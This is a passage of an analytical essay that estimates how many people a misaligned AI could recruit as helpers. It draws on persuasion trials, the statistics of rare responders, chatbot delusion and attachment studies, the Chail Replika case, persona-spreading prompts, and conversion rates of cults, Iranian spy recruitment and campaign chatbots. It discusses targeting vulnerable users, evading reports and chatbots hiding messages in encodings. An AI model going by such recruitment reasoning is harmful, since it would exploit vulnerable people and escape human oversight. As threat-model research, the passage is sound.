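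In an exploratory analysis of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on actions was concentrated among those who already had. If the same holds for more serious requests, an AI would find most of its helpers among people who already sympathized with its aim, and might have to change very few minds.

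### The case that people respond alike

The strongest evidence against large differences predates most research on AI persuasion. *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, draws on many survey experiments in which people received information or arguments about political issues. Coppock finds that people move a little in the direction of the information they receive, although many researchers had expected them to reject unwelcome information or even harden their views against it. Republicans and Democrats move in the same direction and by similar amounts, as do other groups that differ in their opinions or backgrounds, so the gaps between groups remain.

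This weakens the argument about recruits in two ways. If susceptibility varied enormously and depended heavily on education, age or politics, the groups' average responses should differ far more than they do. If such characteristics predict little, an AI cannot use them to choose whom to approach and would have to find persuadable people by talking to them, at the risk that someone reports it.

The results of the AI trials are mostly consistent with Coppock's. Trust in AI may be an exception, and researchers had no reason to examine it in experiments with human-written messages.

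But similar groups can contain very different individuals. Suppose that one person in 1,000 in each political party would do almost anything an AI asked, and that everyone else is persuaded slightly and to the same degree. The parties would have the same average response, as Coppock's thesis predicts, even though each contained people the AI could recruit. Comparing men with women or the young with the old would not reveal these people either, unless they were much more common in one group. A person's susceptibility might depend on a recent bereavement or a debt, which surveys about politics rarely ask about.

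### Why an average can hide individual differences

The effect of a conversation on a person is the difference between the opinion they hold after it and the opinion they would have held without it. Nobody can observe both. A trial can still estimate the average effect, because the average of the individual effects equals the difference in average opinion between the group that had the conversation and the group that didn't. But it can't directly measure how much the effects vary from person to person, because that depends on how each person's two possible opinions pair up, and a trial observes only one of them.

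Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that even an unlimited number of participants would not settle the question. On a 100-point scale, an average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a tenth of people moved 100 points and the rest did not move.

Researchers can still set limits on what is possible. Suppose that 40 percent of the control group and 50 percent of the treatment group agree with a statement. At least 10 percent of people must have switched to agreement because of the conversation. The true figure could be as high as 50 percent, if everyone who agreed after the conversation was a convert and the 40 percent who would have agreed anyway had all turned against the statement. More generally, if p₀ is the share agreeing in the control group and p₁ the share agreeing in the treatment group, the share of converts lies between

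p₁ − p₀ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀

If the conversation turns nobody against the statement, exactly 10 percent of people are converts. Coppock found that groups rarely move away from the evidence, which makes this assumption more plausible, though a few individuals still could.

These limits converge for extreme requests. If nobody would leak a confidential file without persuasion, p₀ is zero, and both limits equal p₁. Everyone in the treatment group who leaked the file would be a convert, and researchers could count them. The identification problem is therefore serious for ordinary opinions, which change for many reasons, but it almost disappears for acts that people hardly ever commit unprompted. Researchers would still need enough participants to observe a rare event.

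When participants answer on a numerical scale, researchers can also compare how widely opinions are spread in the two groups. A conversation that moved everyone equally would leave the spread unchanged, so a real difference in spread means that people responded differently. If σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of opinion in the control and treatment groups, the standard deviation of the individual effects lies between

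|σ₁ − σ₀| and σ₁ + σ₀

However, equal spreads are only weak evidence that a conversation affects everyone equally. Suppose that opinions in the control group average 50 points with a standard deviation of 30. If the conversation moves everyone up by 10 points, the standard deviation stays at 30. If it moves a tenth of people from 0 to 100 and leaves everyone else alone, the standard deviation falls only to about 28. The difference between these cases matters a lot to an AI looking for recruits, but a trial with 1,000 people in each group could fail to detect it by comparing standard deviations.

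Asking people for their opinion before the conversation helps much more, because it removes most of the variation unrelated to persuasion. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, a statistical model based mainly on people's earlier preferences explained 94 percent of the variation in their later ones. The published figures imply that the unexplained part had a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, compared with about 43 for opinions as a whole. If the unexplained spread was similar in both groups, the standard deviation of individual effects could not be much more than 21 points. That would rule out a tenth of people moving 100 points while nobody else moved, which would give a standard deviation of 30.

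It would not rule out a small tail of very persuadable people. If one person in 1,000 moved 90 points further than everyone else, a group of about 1,150 would contain only about one such person, who would raise the group's unexplained standard deviation from 10.6 to about 11.0. With groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. Anyone reading through the answers would notice a 90-point change, but could not be sure that the participant had read the scale correctly.

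Repeated conversations with the same people are a better test, because someone who moves a long way on issue after issue is probably unusually easy to persuade. Much of the data may already exist. In the three opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations, or about four each. The main analysis allowed for differences in people's general level of agreement but estimated a single average effect for each type of persuader.

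The researchers measured individual differences among the human persuaders, most of whom held many conversations. They estimated that a new persuader drawn at random from any of their groups would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of outperforming the AI. A similar analysis of the people being persuaded could show how much lasting susceptibility varies. It would be less informative about the most susceptible people, because it would assume a bell curve, as the estimate for persuaders did, and that assumption is least reliable at the extremes.

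### How rare a person can a trial miss?

If none of the n people in a trial carries out a particular request, the true rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and it follows from the Poisson formula. When each person has a small probability p of carrying out the request, the chance that nobody does is about e^(−np), which is 5 percent when np is about 3. A rate higher than 3/n would therefore have produced at least one case more than 95 percent of the time.

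Kalla's experiment had 3,160 people, which puts the limit at about 1 in 1,050. The limit for hidden persuasion is higher, because only one of the three groups received it. If the groups were of equal size, about 1,050 people did, and the limit would be about 1 in 350.

These limits are far above the rates that matter for the argument about recruits. At a rate of 1 in 1,050, an AI that approached a million people would recruit about 950 on average, and one that approached a company's 2,000 employees would recruit about two. The table shows the rates that trials of different sizes could rule out if they found no cases.

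| People tested, with no cases | Highest plausible rate | Recruits expected at that rate in a pool of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 770 | 1 in 257 | 3,900 |
| 3,160 | 1 in 1,050 | 950 |
| 42,357 | 1 in 14,100 | 71 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The first three rows match the numbers of people in Talk2AI, Kalla's experiment and the 2025 British trials. The last row shows how many people researchers would have to test to rule out a rate above the 1 in 100,000 used earlier. The figures are upper limits, and a trial with no cases is not evidence that the true rate is close to them, because the rate could also be zero.

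The uncertainty is even greater because none of these trials asked people to do anything disloyal or dangerous, such as handing over an employer's password.

### Small requests and willing participants

The acts that researchers measured required little of participants. In the donation experiment, participants could give away at most £1, which the researchers had just provided. Signing a petition took a few minutes and carried little risk. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the behaviors they studied as relatively low-cost and call for research on higher-stakes ones.

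Susceptibility depends on the request, so results from small requests could overstate or understate how susceptible people are to serious ones. A rise of 20 percentage points in signatures doesn't tell us what share of people an AI could recruit, and the few who would agree to a serious request may not be those who responded most to the small one. Someone with a grievance against an employer might ignore a charity appeal but listen closely to an AI that offered revenge.

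The participants also chose to take part, through survey panels or crowdsourcing sites. Some studies then lost many of those who had signed up. In Talk2AI, Carrillo and colleagues began with 2,644 registered users and kept the 770 who completed all four conversations and every questionnaire. People who stay for four weeks of conversations with an AI may be more open to it than those who leave.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations might respond differently. If those people are harder to persuade, the trials overstate the average effect in the population. The trials could also understate the share of highly susceptible people, since someone in a personal crisis is probably less likely to fill in surveys about public policy. The rule of three assumes that participants are a random sample of the pool. If the most susceptible people seldom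 volunteer, even a trial of 300,000 volunteers might include too few of them to estimate how common they are.

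## What happens to the most affected users of chatbots?

Everyday chatbot use can reveal rare reactions that trials of AI persuasion miss. More than a billion people use chatbots, including many who are ill, lonely or in trouble, so even a reaction that occurs in 1 person in 100,000 will affect thousands. But nobody randomly assigned these people to use a chatbot or go without one, so it is hard to tell which reactions the chatbots caused.

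### Signs of crisis and attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy). About 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, for instance at the expense of their relationships or obligations. Some users fall into more than one group.

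*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. If 0.15 percent of them were attached, that would be about 1.2 million people. This is only an illustration, because the percentage is uncertain and the two figures may not refer to the same week.

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside experts review them, and looked for matches in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that small errors matter a great deal when a condition is this rare. If its system wrongly flagged only 1 healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up more than two-thirds of the 0.07 percent.

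The estimates also describe users' condition without measuring how ChatGPT affected it. Some people would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if they had never used ChatGPT. Attachment to ChatGPT does require using it, but the figure doesn't show what attached users would do for ChatGPT.

### Acting on a chatbot's guidance

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring what users do. Their Anthropic-led study covered 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

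A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. The potential for false beliefs was mild, for example, if Claude failed to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe if it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest. More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is an easy standard to meet on a scale with only four levels.

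The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users had adopted distorted beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or moved away, and most went on believing. In another 0.018 percent, or about 1 in 5,600, users had acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and then regretted it.

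These rates are far higher than the 1 in 100,000 used in the earlier recruitment example, but they don't measure how often an AI could recruit someone. Claude had not asked anyone to do anything on its behalf. The users were pursuing their own concerns, and in the most common pattern of false belief, they asked Claude to confirm the belief and it did. The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so one troubled user could account for dozens of cases. Sharma and colleagues think they missed many other cases, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

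Among the study's conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common when the user was emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an AI could learn from ordinary conversation who is likely to act on its advice. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and people who enjoy such a conversation have little reason to report it.

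The risk was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. An engineer's conversations at work may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same engineer would respond to a chatbot during a divorce.

### Nineteen users with delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied severe cases in more detail. They collected chat logs from 19 people, many of them from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so they used a language model to check each message for features from a list of 28. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78 percent of a sample of 560 labels.

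The chatbots attributed grand importance to the users or their ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient and expressed friendship or love for it. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may have turned to romance.

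Many of the delusions were about the users' own importance. Some users believed they had supernatural powers or had invented faster-than-light travel. A few acted or planned to act on their beliefs outside the conversation. One decided to notify space agencies of a discovery, one tried to found a church, and one began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and concluded that its employees had to die. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

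When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbots sometimes discouraged violence and sometimes encouraged it. Moore and colleagues put the rate of encouragement at 17 percent in one passage and 33 percent in another. One user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and take revenge afterward if he still wanted to.

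Little of this served the chatbot. Users came closest to serving it when they tried to keep "their" chatbot alive, devising rituals and coded messages to carry its personality from one session to the next. In one case, a user asked the chatbot to write such a message and then pasted it into conversation after conversation.

Because these people came forward after being harmed, their logs show what severe cases look like but not how common they are. The logs also don't easily show whether the user led the chatbot or the chatbot led the user. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 people recruited in much the same way. Their statistical model used earlier messages to predict whether the next one would endorse a delusion.

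Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit the logs much worse, which is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echoed what users already believed. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's next reply, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted longer. Over time the largest influence was the chatbot's own earlier messages, which kept a delusion going once it had begun. Something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could still explain part of this pattern. An experiment could rule that out, but Mehta and colleagues consider one unethical.

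They also found that the strength of the chatbot's influence varied less across users than the strength of the user's influence varied across chatbots. This is weak evidence that people respond alike, because all 19 users had already experienced delusions while using a chatbot, and comparing them cannot show how much they differ from everyone else.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 589 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviors characteristic of those spirals.

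### People who acted on a chatbot's behalf

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) reports that many people in online communities devoted to AI companions and personas grieved for it as they would for a friend or lover. Users campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days. Lopez credits the model with inspiring the campaign but gives no evidence that it asked anyone to take part. It contributed through the attachment users had formed in earlier conversations with it.

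The campaigners broke no rules and were asking for something they wanted themselves, but they got a company to reverse its decision to retire an AI model, an outcome a misaligned AI might also want. The campaign was public and relied on many people, so it was closer to a mass movement than to the recruitment of a few well-placed people.

Lopez also looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners promoted AI personas, which are characters that chatbots adopt in conversation. Typically a user reported that a persona had "awakened" and then began to post manifestos written mostly by the chatbot. Some users set up forums and websites or called for AI rights. Others circulated prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few of these prompts, and about half worked.

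In one exchange, two chatbots switched to an encoding that people cannot read without a tool, while their users presumably kept copying messages between them. Lopez thinks the users no longer knew what the messages contained. If so, they were literally unknowing recruits, although the messages Lopez decoded included commitments to nonviolence.

According to Lopez, the strongest predictors of involvement were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Sexual or romantic roleplay did not seem to matter. The people affected ranged from homeless addicts to successful software developers. These are one observer's impressions of people who chose to post in public, and there was no comparison group, so we cannot tell from them how much any trait raises the risk.

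A commenter objected to calling the personas parasites, arguing that users who posted odd texts because they believed a sentient being was in distress were showing misguided altruism. Lopez replied that a host's good intentions do not make a relationship less parasitic, and that many users also enjoyed the inflated importance the chatbot gave them. An AI could use either motive. But if the commenter is right, it could recruit anyone who believes an AI's claim to be sentient, as the Google engineer Blake Lemoine did in 2022, and not only people who are ill.

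Lopez thinks the personas most likely spread without any plan, because those that prompted users to share them became more common. The evidence therefore shows that some people will spend months promoting an AI character, but not that any AI set out to find them.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), from an English court, describes the best-documented case of a chatbot playing a part in a violent plan. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen.

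Chail formed the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9. He did not join Replika, an app that lets users create AI companions, until December 2, when he began talking to a companion called Sarai.

Three days later Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked on December 13 whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so. On December 22 he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On the eve of the attempt it said it would never let him die, but agreed that death would unite them. He later told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

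Sarai also gave him a reason to stop, having told him on December 11 that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, and that he walked up to an officer and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted this account. Two of the psychiatrists who gave evidence thought that the chatbot had, or might have, encouraged him, and one said that his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to it. The record supports the view that a companion can strengthen a plan someone already has, but it contains no sign that Sarai had an aim of its own or supplied the idea.

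### Whether illness came first

Chail made his plan months before he started using Replika, and Hilliard found that Chail also had the idea of killing the Queen before he became psychotic. He was psychotic by the day of the attempt and may have started becoming so as early as September, well before he first used the chatbot.

Other cases show the same order. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and begun treatment when he started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

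Health records can show how often clinicians encounter such cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, published in October 2026, draws on the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care. After an automated search and a manual review, the researchers classed 28 of them, or about 1 in 7,700, as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had psychotic ideas about AI, and 17 had mentioned AI neutrally.

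The true number could be higher, because chatbot use is recorded only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks. The study also counts cases among patients without comparing chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite another review of psychiatric case notes, by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This is also a count of cases, so it doesn't show how those patients would have fared without a chatbot.

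*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that reports of this kind can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that it does. The case report on manic psychosis calls for studies that follow whole populations over time. Such studies could compare people's health before and after they started using chatbots, to separate the chatbot's effect from the tendency of people who are becoming ill to use one more.

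The uncertainty about whether chatbots cause delusions matters less for recruitment than for medicine, because an AI looking for helpers could approach people who were already ill. If chatbots can also cause delusions in healthy people, however, an AI could increase the number of highly susceptible people as well as search for them, and the number of potential recruits would depend partly on how long it had been talking to people.

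### What such helpers would be worth

None of these chatbots appears to have been trying to recruit anyone. A system that was trying to could choose whom to cultivate, remember what persuaded each person, and ask for something specific, so it might get much more from the same users. The size of the gain is unknown, and Kalla's field experiment is a reason not to assume it would be large, since eight weeks of deliberate but hidden persuasion hardly changed people's political views.

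Many of the most affected users would make poor helpers for a misaligned AI. Users who promoted their chatbot's persona posted so often that moderators shut them down. Minutes before he surrendered, Chail sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing his intentions. But he had hidden the plan from his family for months, and wrote that he had lied to nearly everyone except Sarai, his chatbot. Although psychosis made him erratic, he could still keep a secret and prepare carefully.

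Even a devoted user may not do as a chatbot asks. Chail questioned whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. According to Lopez, users most often broke free of a persona when it told a lie too blatant for them to accept. The GPT-4o campaign shows that attached users will work to keep a companion they love, but it doesn't show that they would go much further and harm an employer or a stranger because it asked them to.

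A rough calculation shows how much these limits matter. If 1 in 1,000 of the 1.2 million attached users would take a serious risk for a chatbot, that would be 1,200 people, enough for any plan that almost anyone could help with. But suppose the plan needs one of 1,000 people in particular jobs, who all use ChatGPT every week and are as likely as other users to be attached and willing. The expected number of recruits among them is then 0.0015, so the chance of finding even one is about 1 in 670.

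## How many people do mass recruiters win over?

Religious movements, intelligence services and political campaigns, unlike those chatbots, set out to win people over, and they often approach large numbers of strangers. For a few of them, we have counts of how many people they approached and how many agreed, which give a rough idea of real conversion rates.

### Who joined the Unification Church

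Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954. By the 1970s his followers, known as Moonies, were recruiting young people in public places across the United States and Europe. Many parents could not understand why their children would give up promising futures for a preacher who might marry them to someone they had met hours earlier. They concluded that the church was brainwashing its recruits, and some paid to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed". The alarm grew after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of another preacher, Jim Jones, died at Jonestown in Guyana, many by drinking poison.

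In her 1984 book *The Making of a Moonie*, the sociologist Eileen Barker examined the theory that the Unification Church brainwashed its converts. She studied the church's workshops, which its critics regarded as its most powerful means of conversion. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that 90 percent of those who attended a workshop did not join, and most who did join left within two years. A review of the book in The Spectator (1984) reports that, of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop, 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

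According to another summary, quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, "fewer than 25%" of workshop guests joined for more than a week, and 5 percent were still full-time members after one year. The same summary reports that of everyone who visited a Moonie center at least once, fewer than 1 in 200 were still in the movement two years later. If 4 percent of workshop guests stayed that long, and all lasting members had attended a workshop, then at most about one visitor in eight attended one.

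Barker also gave out questionnaires, and British Religion in Numbers lists the samples as 1,621 workshop applicants, 217 attenders and 224 British members. These are sample sizes, so dividing one by another does not give a conversion rate.

Barker concluded that mind control could not adequately explain membership. If the church had a technique that nobody could resist, nearly everyone who attended a workshop would have joined and stayed. She also noted that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on accounts from former members who had been deprogrammed. People who had left on their own described the church much less harshly.

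The same figures look better to a recruiter who needs only a few people. Out of 1,000 workshop guests, about 100 would join for more than a week and 40 would still be working for the church full-time two years later. Full-time work is a far larger commitment than signing a petition. A plan that needed only one quick act would not require people to stay for two years, so the 100 might matter more than the 40.

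But the counts do not show whether a tenth of the guests were highly susceptible or every guest had about a one-in-ten chance of joining. The difference matters to a recruiter choosing whom to invite.

Barker's work suggests that choosing likely converts would have been hard. Psychological tests found little evidence that converts were weaker or more disturbed than other people. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) reports that converts in the West were disproportionately young, white, middle-class and well educated. The church offered them something they felt, or could easily be led to feel, was missing from their lives, and what was missing differed from person to person. However, the workshop guests had already selected themselves by agreeing to spend two days with church members.

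Barker estimates that in the late 1970s and the 1980s the church never had more than a few thousand members in the West, and at most a few hundred in Britain. Five hundred members in a British population of about 56 million would be roughly 1 person in 110,000. That happens to be close to the 1 in 100,000 used in the earlier calculations, but it isn't a conversion rate, because most British people never received an invitation.

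Many more people thought well of Moon than joined him. In a survey of just over 1,000 Americans born between 1940 and 1952, 97 percent had heard of him and 1 percent said they admired him. That 1 percent is only about ten respondents, so it is imprecise, but across the whole generation it would mean some 400,000 admirers, at least 100 times the number of members his church had in America. Counting the people who sympathize with a cause therefore greatly overstates how many would give up their ordinary lives for it.

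### Strangers recruited online

A misaligned AI would probably make its first approach online, as Iranian intelligence has done in Israel. According to Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign* (2026), recruiters typically contact people through the messaging app Telegram, pay them for simple assignments, and then ask for something more sensitive. Oded Ailam, a former head of counterterrorism at the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad, told JNS (*Iran’s new espionage playbook*) that the recruiters approach thousands of Israelis and no longer vet them thoroughly. Like Herley's scammers, they let people select themselves by replying.

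Israel's internal security service, Shin Bet, exposed 13 serious cases in 2024, and prosecutors indicted 27 Israelis in them, Iran International reported. In 2025, according to Shin Bet figures in The Jerusalem Post (2026), 25 people were indicted and 120 spying incidents were thwarted. By June 2026 the authorities had arrested at least 70 people, according to New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran*, which cites Haaretz. A month later, police said prosecutors had filed indictments in more than 60 cases.

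In December 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* reported six more arrests, all of people in their twenties. These counts overlap, and some are of people while others are of cases, so adding them would be a mistake.

Shin Bet said that Iranian plots to use Israelis as spies rose by 400 percent in 2025, but the number of people indicted hardly changed. The extra attempts may have reached warier people, or the police may have stepped in earlier. Some people recruited in 2025 may also not have been indicted until 2026.

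Most of the Jewish Israelis who spied for Iran did it for money, according to Shin Bet. A police commander interviewed in Ynet's *The four sins* also ranked money first among their motives, followed by weak commitment to the state. New Lines Magazine reports that nearly all the recruits received a few hundred dollars at most. Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran* describes one exception, a network of seven suspects who reportedly received about $300,000.

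A larger offer might have won over more people, or persuaded the same people to do more. *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) reports that Mordechai Maman, a 72-year-old accused of discussing assassinations with Iranian agents, told his interrogators he did not know what he would have done for a million dollars.

Many of the recruits may not have known whom they were helping. According to Haaretz, most of the detainees thought they were answering genuine offers of work, and the tasks often seemed banal. If so, they were unknowing recruits, though people arrested for spying have an obvious reason to claim ignorance.

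The tasks in known cases range from taking photographs to setting cars on fire and plotting murder. Vladislav Victorsson allegedly hid money, burned vehicles and agreed to consider an assassination. The Washington Institute has documented at least 31 plots by Israelis whom Iran recruited, but no successful assassination. No published count shows how many people stopped after the first task or the second. Without that count, we can't tell whether small tasks made people more willing to accept serious ones or only identified those who would have accepted them anyway.

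These figures also don't show what share of the recruits the authorities caught, because they include only people the authorities found. Investigators told Fox News that they believe more suspects are at large. Detection could also be slow. According to Israel National News, two air force technicians were allegedly in contact with an Iranian agent for about a year.

The only evidence on the conversion rate is Ailam's estimate that recruiters approached "thousands" of people. If they approached 2,000, 70 arrests would be a rate of 3.5 percent, and if they approached 10,000, the rate would be 0.7 percent. The true rate could be well outside this range, since the arrests and the estimate may cover different periods, some recruits remain undetected, and some suspects may be innocent. Some suspects may also have contacted Iran themselves, as a man did in one case described in Ynet's *Small jobs,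 quick cash*. The 70 arrests amount to about 1 in 140,000 of Israel's roughly 10 million people, but most Israelis probably never received an offer.

If an AI converted around 1 percent of the people it approached, and 1 in 100 of those who refused reported the approach, it would have about an even chance of gaining a recruit before the first report. That one report could be enough to stop it. Iran can tolerate many more reports because its recruiters are beyond the reach of the Israeli police and exposing one of them does not end the campaign, whereas an AI running on its developer's computers would have no such protection.

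Recruiters who do not vet people also risk being cheated. Prosecutors say Meir Nahum, a 24-year-old student, posed as an officer in an Israeli intelligence unit, forged military documents with AI, and sold false information to his Iranian handler. He and his brother received about 100,000 shekels. The brothers' lawyer also argues the information was false. If so, Iran paid for a recruit who was no use to it, and a count of arrests would still include him.

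Russian recruiters have used Telegram in a similar way in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, often for arson and sabotage. In one British case, Dylan Earl got in touch with Russia's Wagner Group through Telegram and organized an arson attack in March 2024 on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He recruited other men to start the fire, so the Russian recruiters had to win over only him. A London court jailed him for 17 years in October 2025. We can't tell from this case how many people ignored similar offers.

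### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns keep better records of how many people ignore them. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

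Tadepalli, citing CBS News, writes that 1.7 percent of the voters targeted by one campaign replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That works out to 0.17 to 0.34 percent of everyone targeted, or about 1 in 590 to 1 in 290.

The reply rate is broadly in line with other campaigns, but the hour is less certain. In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), a partner at the texting firm Vector Political also gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent, but for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which could take a few minutes. He says 5 to 10 percent of people reply, but his firm's totals for the year, 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, imply about 1 percent. Sending several texts to each voter could explain some of the gap. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that in a Wisconsin court election, a chatbot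 texted more than 1.1 million voters and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 percent.

These rates are poor for an election campaign. A campaign that texted a million voters would get 17,000 replies and, at best, 3,400 long conversations. If one in ten of those conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain 340 votes. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that a campaign using AI spends $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful but would not transform an election.

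The same rates would be high for recruitment. By sending the million texts, an AI would find between 1,700 and 3,400 people willing to talk to a machine for an hour. It would have to win over only 1 in 340 to 1 in 170 of them to end up with ten recruits, or 1 in 100,000 of those targeted.

It might not manage even that, because having a long chat with someone is very different from recruiting them. People may keep texting because they enjoy arguing, want to waste the other side's time, or have a real question about taxes. Some already support the candidate. Nobody in these conversations has agreed to do anything secret or dangerous, and someone who discusses politics for an hour might stop replying at the first improper request.

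Donations come slightly closer, since they require people to act. CMOtech reports a vendor's figures for a campaign in which nearly 71,000 AI texts produced 115 contributions, or one for every 617 texts. That total is not quite consistent with the vendor's other figures. The vendor says that 2 percent of the texts got a response and that nearly 14 percent of the people who engaged became donors. If everyone who responded counted as engaged, there would have been about 200 donors. The comparison is also limited because giving money to a campaign is lawful and fundraisers often write to existing supporters.

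In that campaign, fewer than 1 percent of recipients opted out, so nearly everyone who was not interested ignored the text. If people ignored a recruiter the same way, very few would report it. But a text that asked for something criminal would give people a reason to call the police, unlike an ordinary campaign text.

### The rates side by side

The table lists the main counts. Only the first eight have a denominator, meaning a known number of people or texts from which to calculate a rate.

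| Starting group | Outcome | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests at a two-day Moonie workshop | Joined for more than a week | 10% | The Spectator |
| Guests at a two-day Moonie workshop | Full-time members two years later | 4% | The Spectator |
| Visitors to a Moonie center | Still in the movement two years later | Under 0.5% | Wikipedia |
| Voters targeted by a midterm chatbot | Replied | 1.7% | Tadepalli |
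| Voters targeted by a midterm chatbot | Stayed for an hour or more | 0.17–0.34% | Tadepalli |
| 2.5 million AI campaign texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% | OPB |
| More than 1.1 million Wisconsin voters | More than 10,000 replies | About 0.9% | Wisconsin Public Radio |
| Nearly 71,000 AI fundraising texts | 115 donations | 0.16% | CMOtech |
| Israelis approached by Iran, number unknown | 27 people indicted in 2024 | Unknown | Iran International |
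| Israelis and foreign residents approached by Iran, number unknown | 25 people indicted in 2025 | Unknown | The Jerusalem Post |
| Israelis approached by Iran, perhaps thousands | At least 70 people arrested by June 2026 | Unknown | New Lines Magazine |

Recruitment rates depend heavily on the stage at which counting starts. The church kept 4 percent of its workshop guests for two years but less than 0.5 percent of the people who visited a center, and it would have kept a far smaller share of those its members stopped in the street. A recruiter who reports only the rate for the last stage can therefore look much more persuasive than one who counts every text message sent.

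The most relevant figure, the share of people approached who agree to break the law for a stranger, is not reliably known. The studied groups with a known number of people approached faced lawful requests, and there is no reliable count for the Iranian cases, in which people agreed to break the law. Those cases show that a mass recruiter can find dozens of such people in a country of 10 million, but the conversion rate is uncertain by at least a factor of five.

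### Is AI persuasion missing from the real world?

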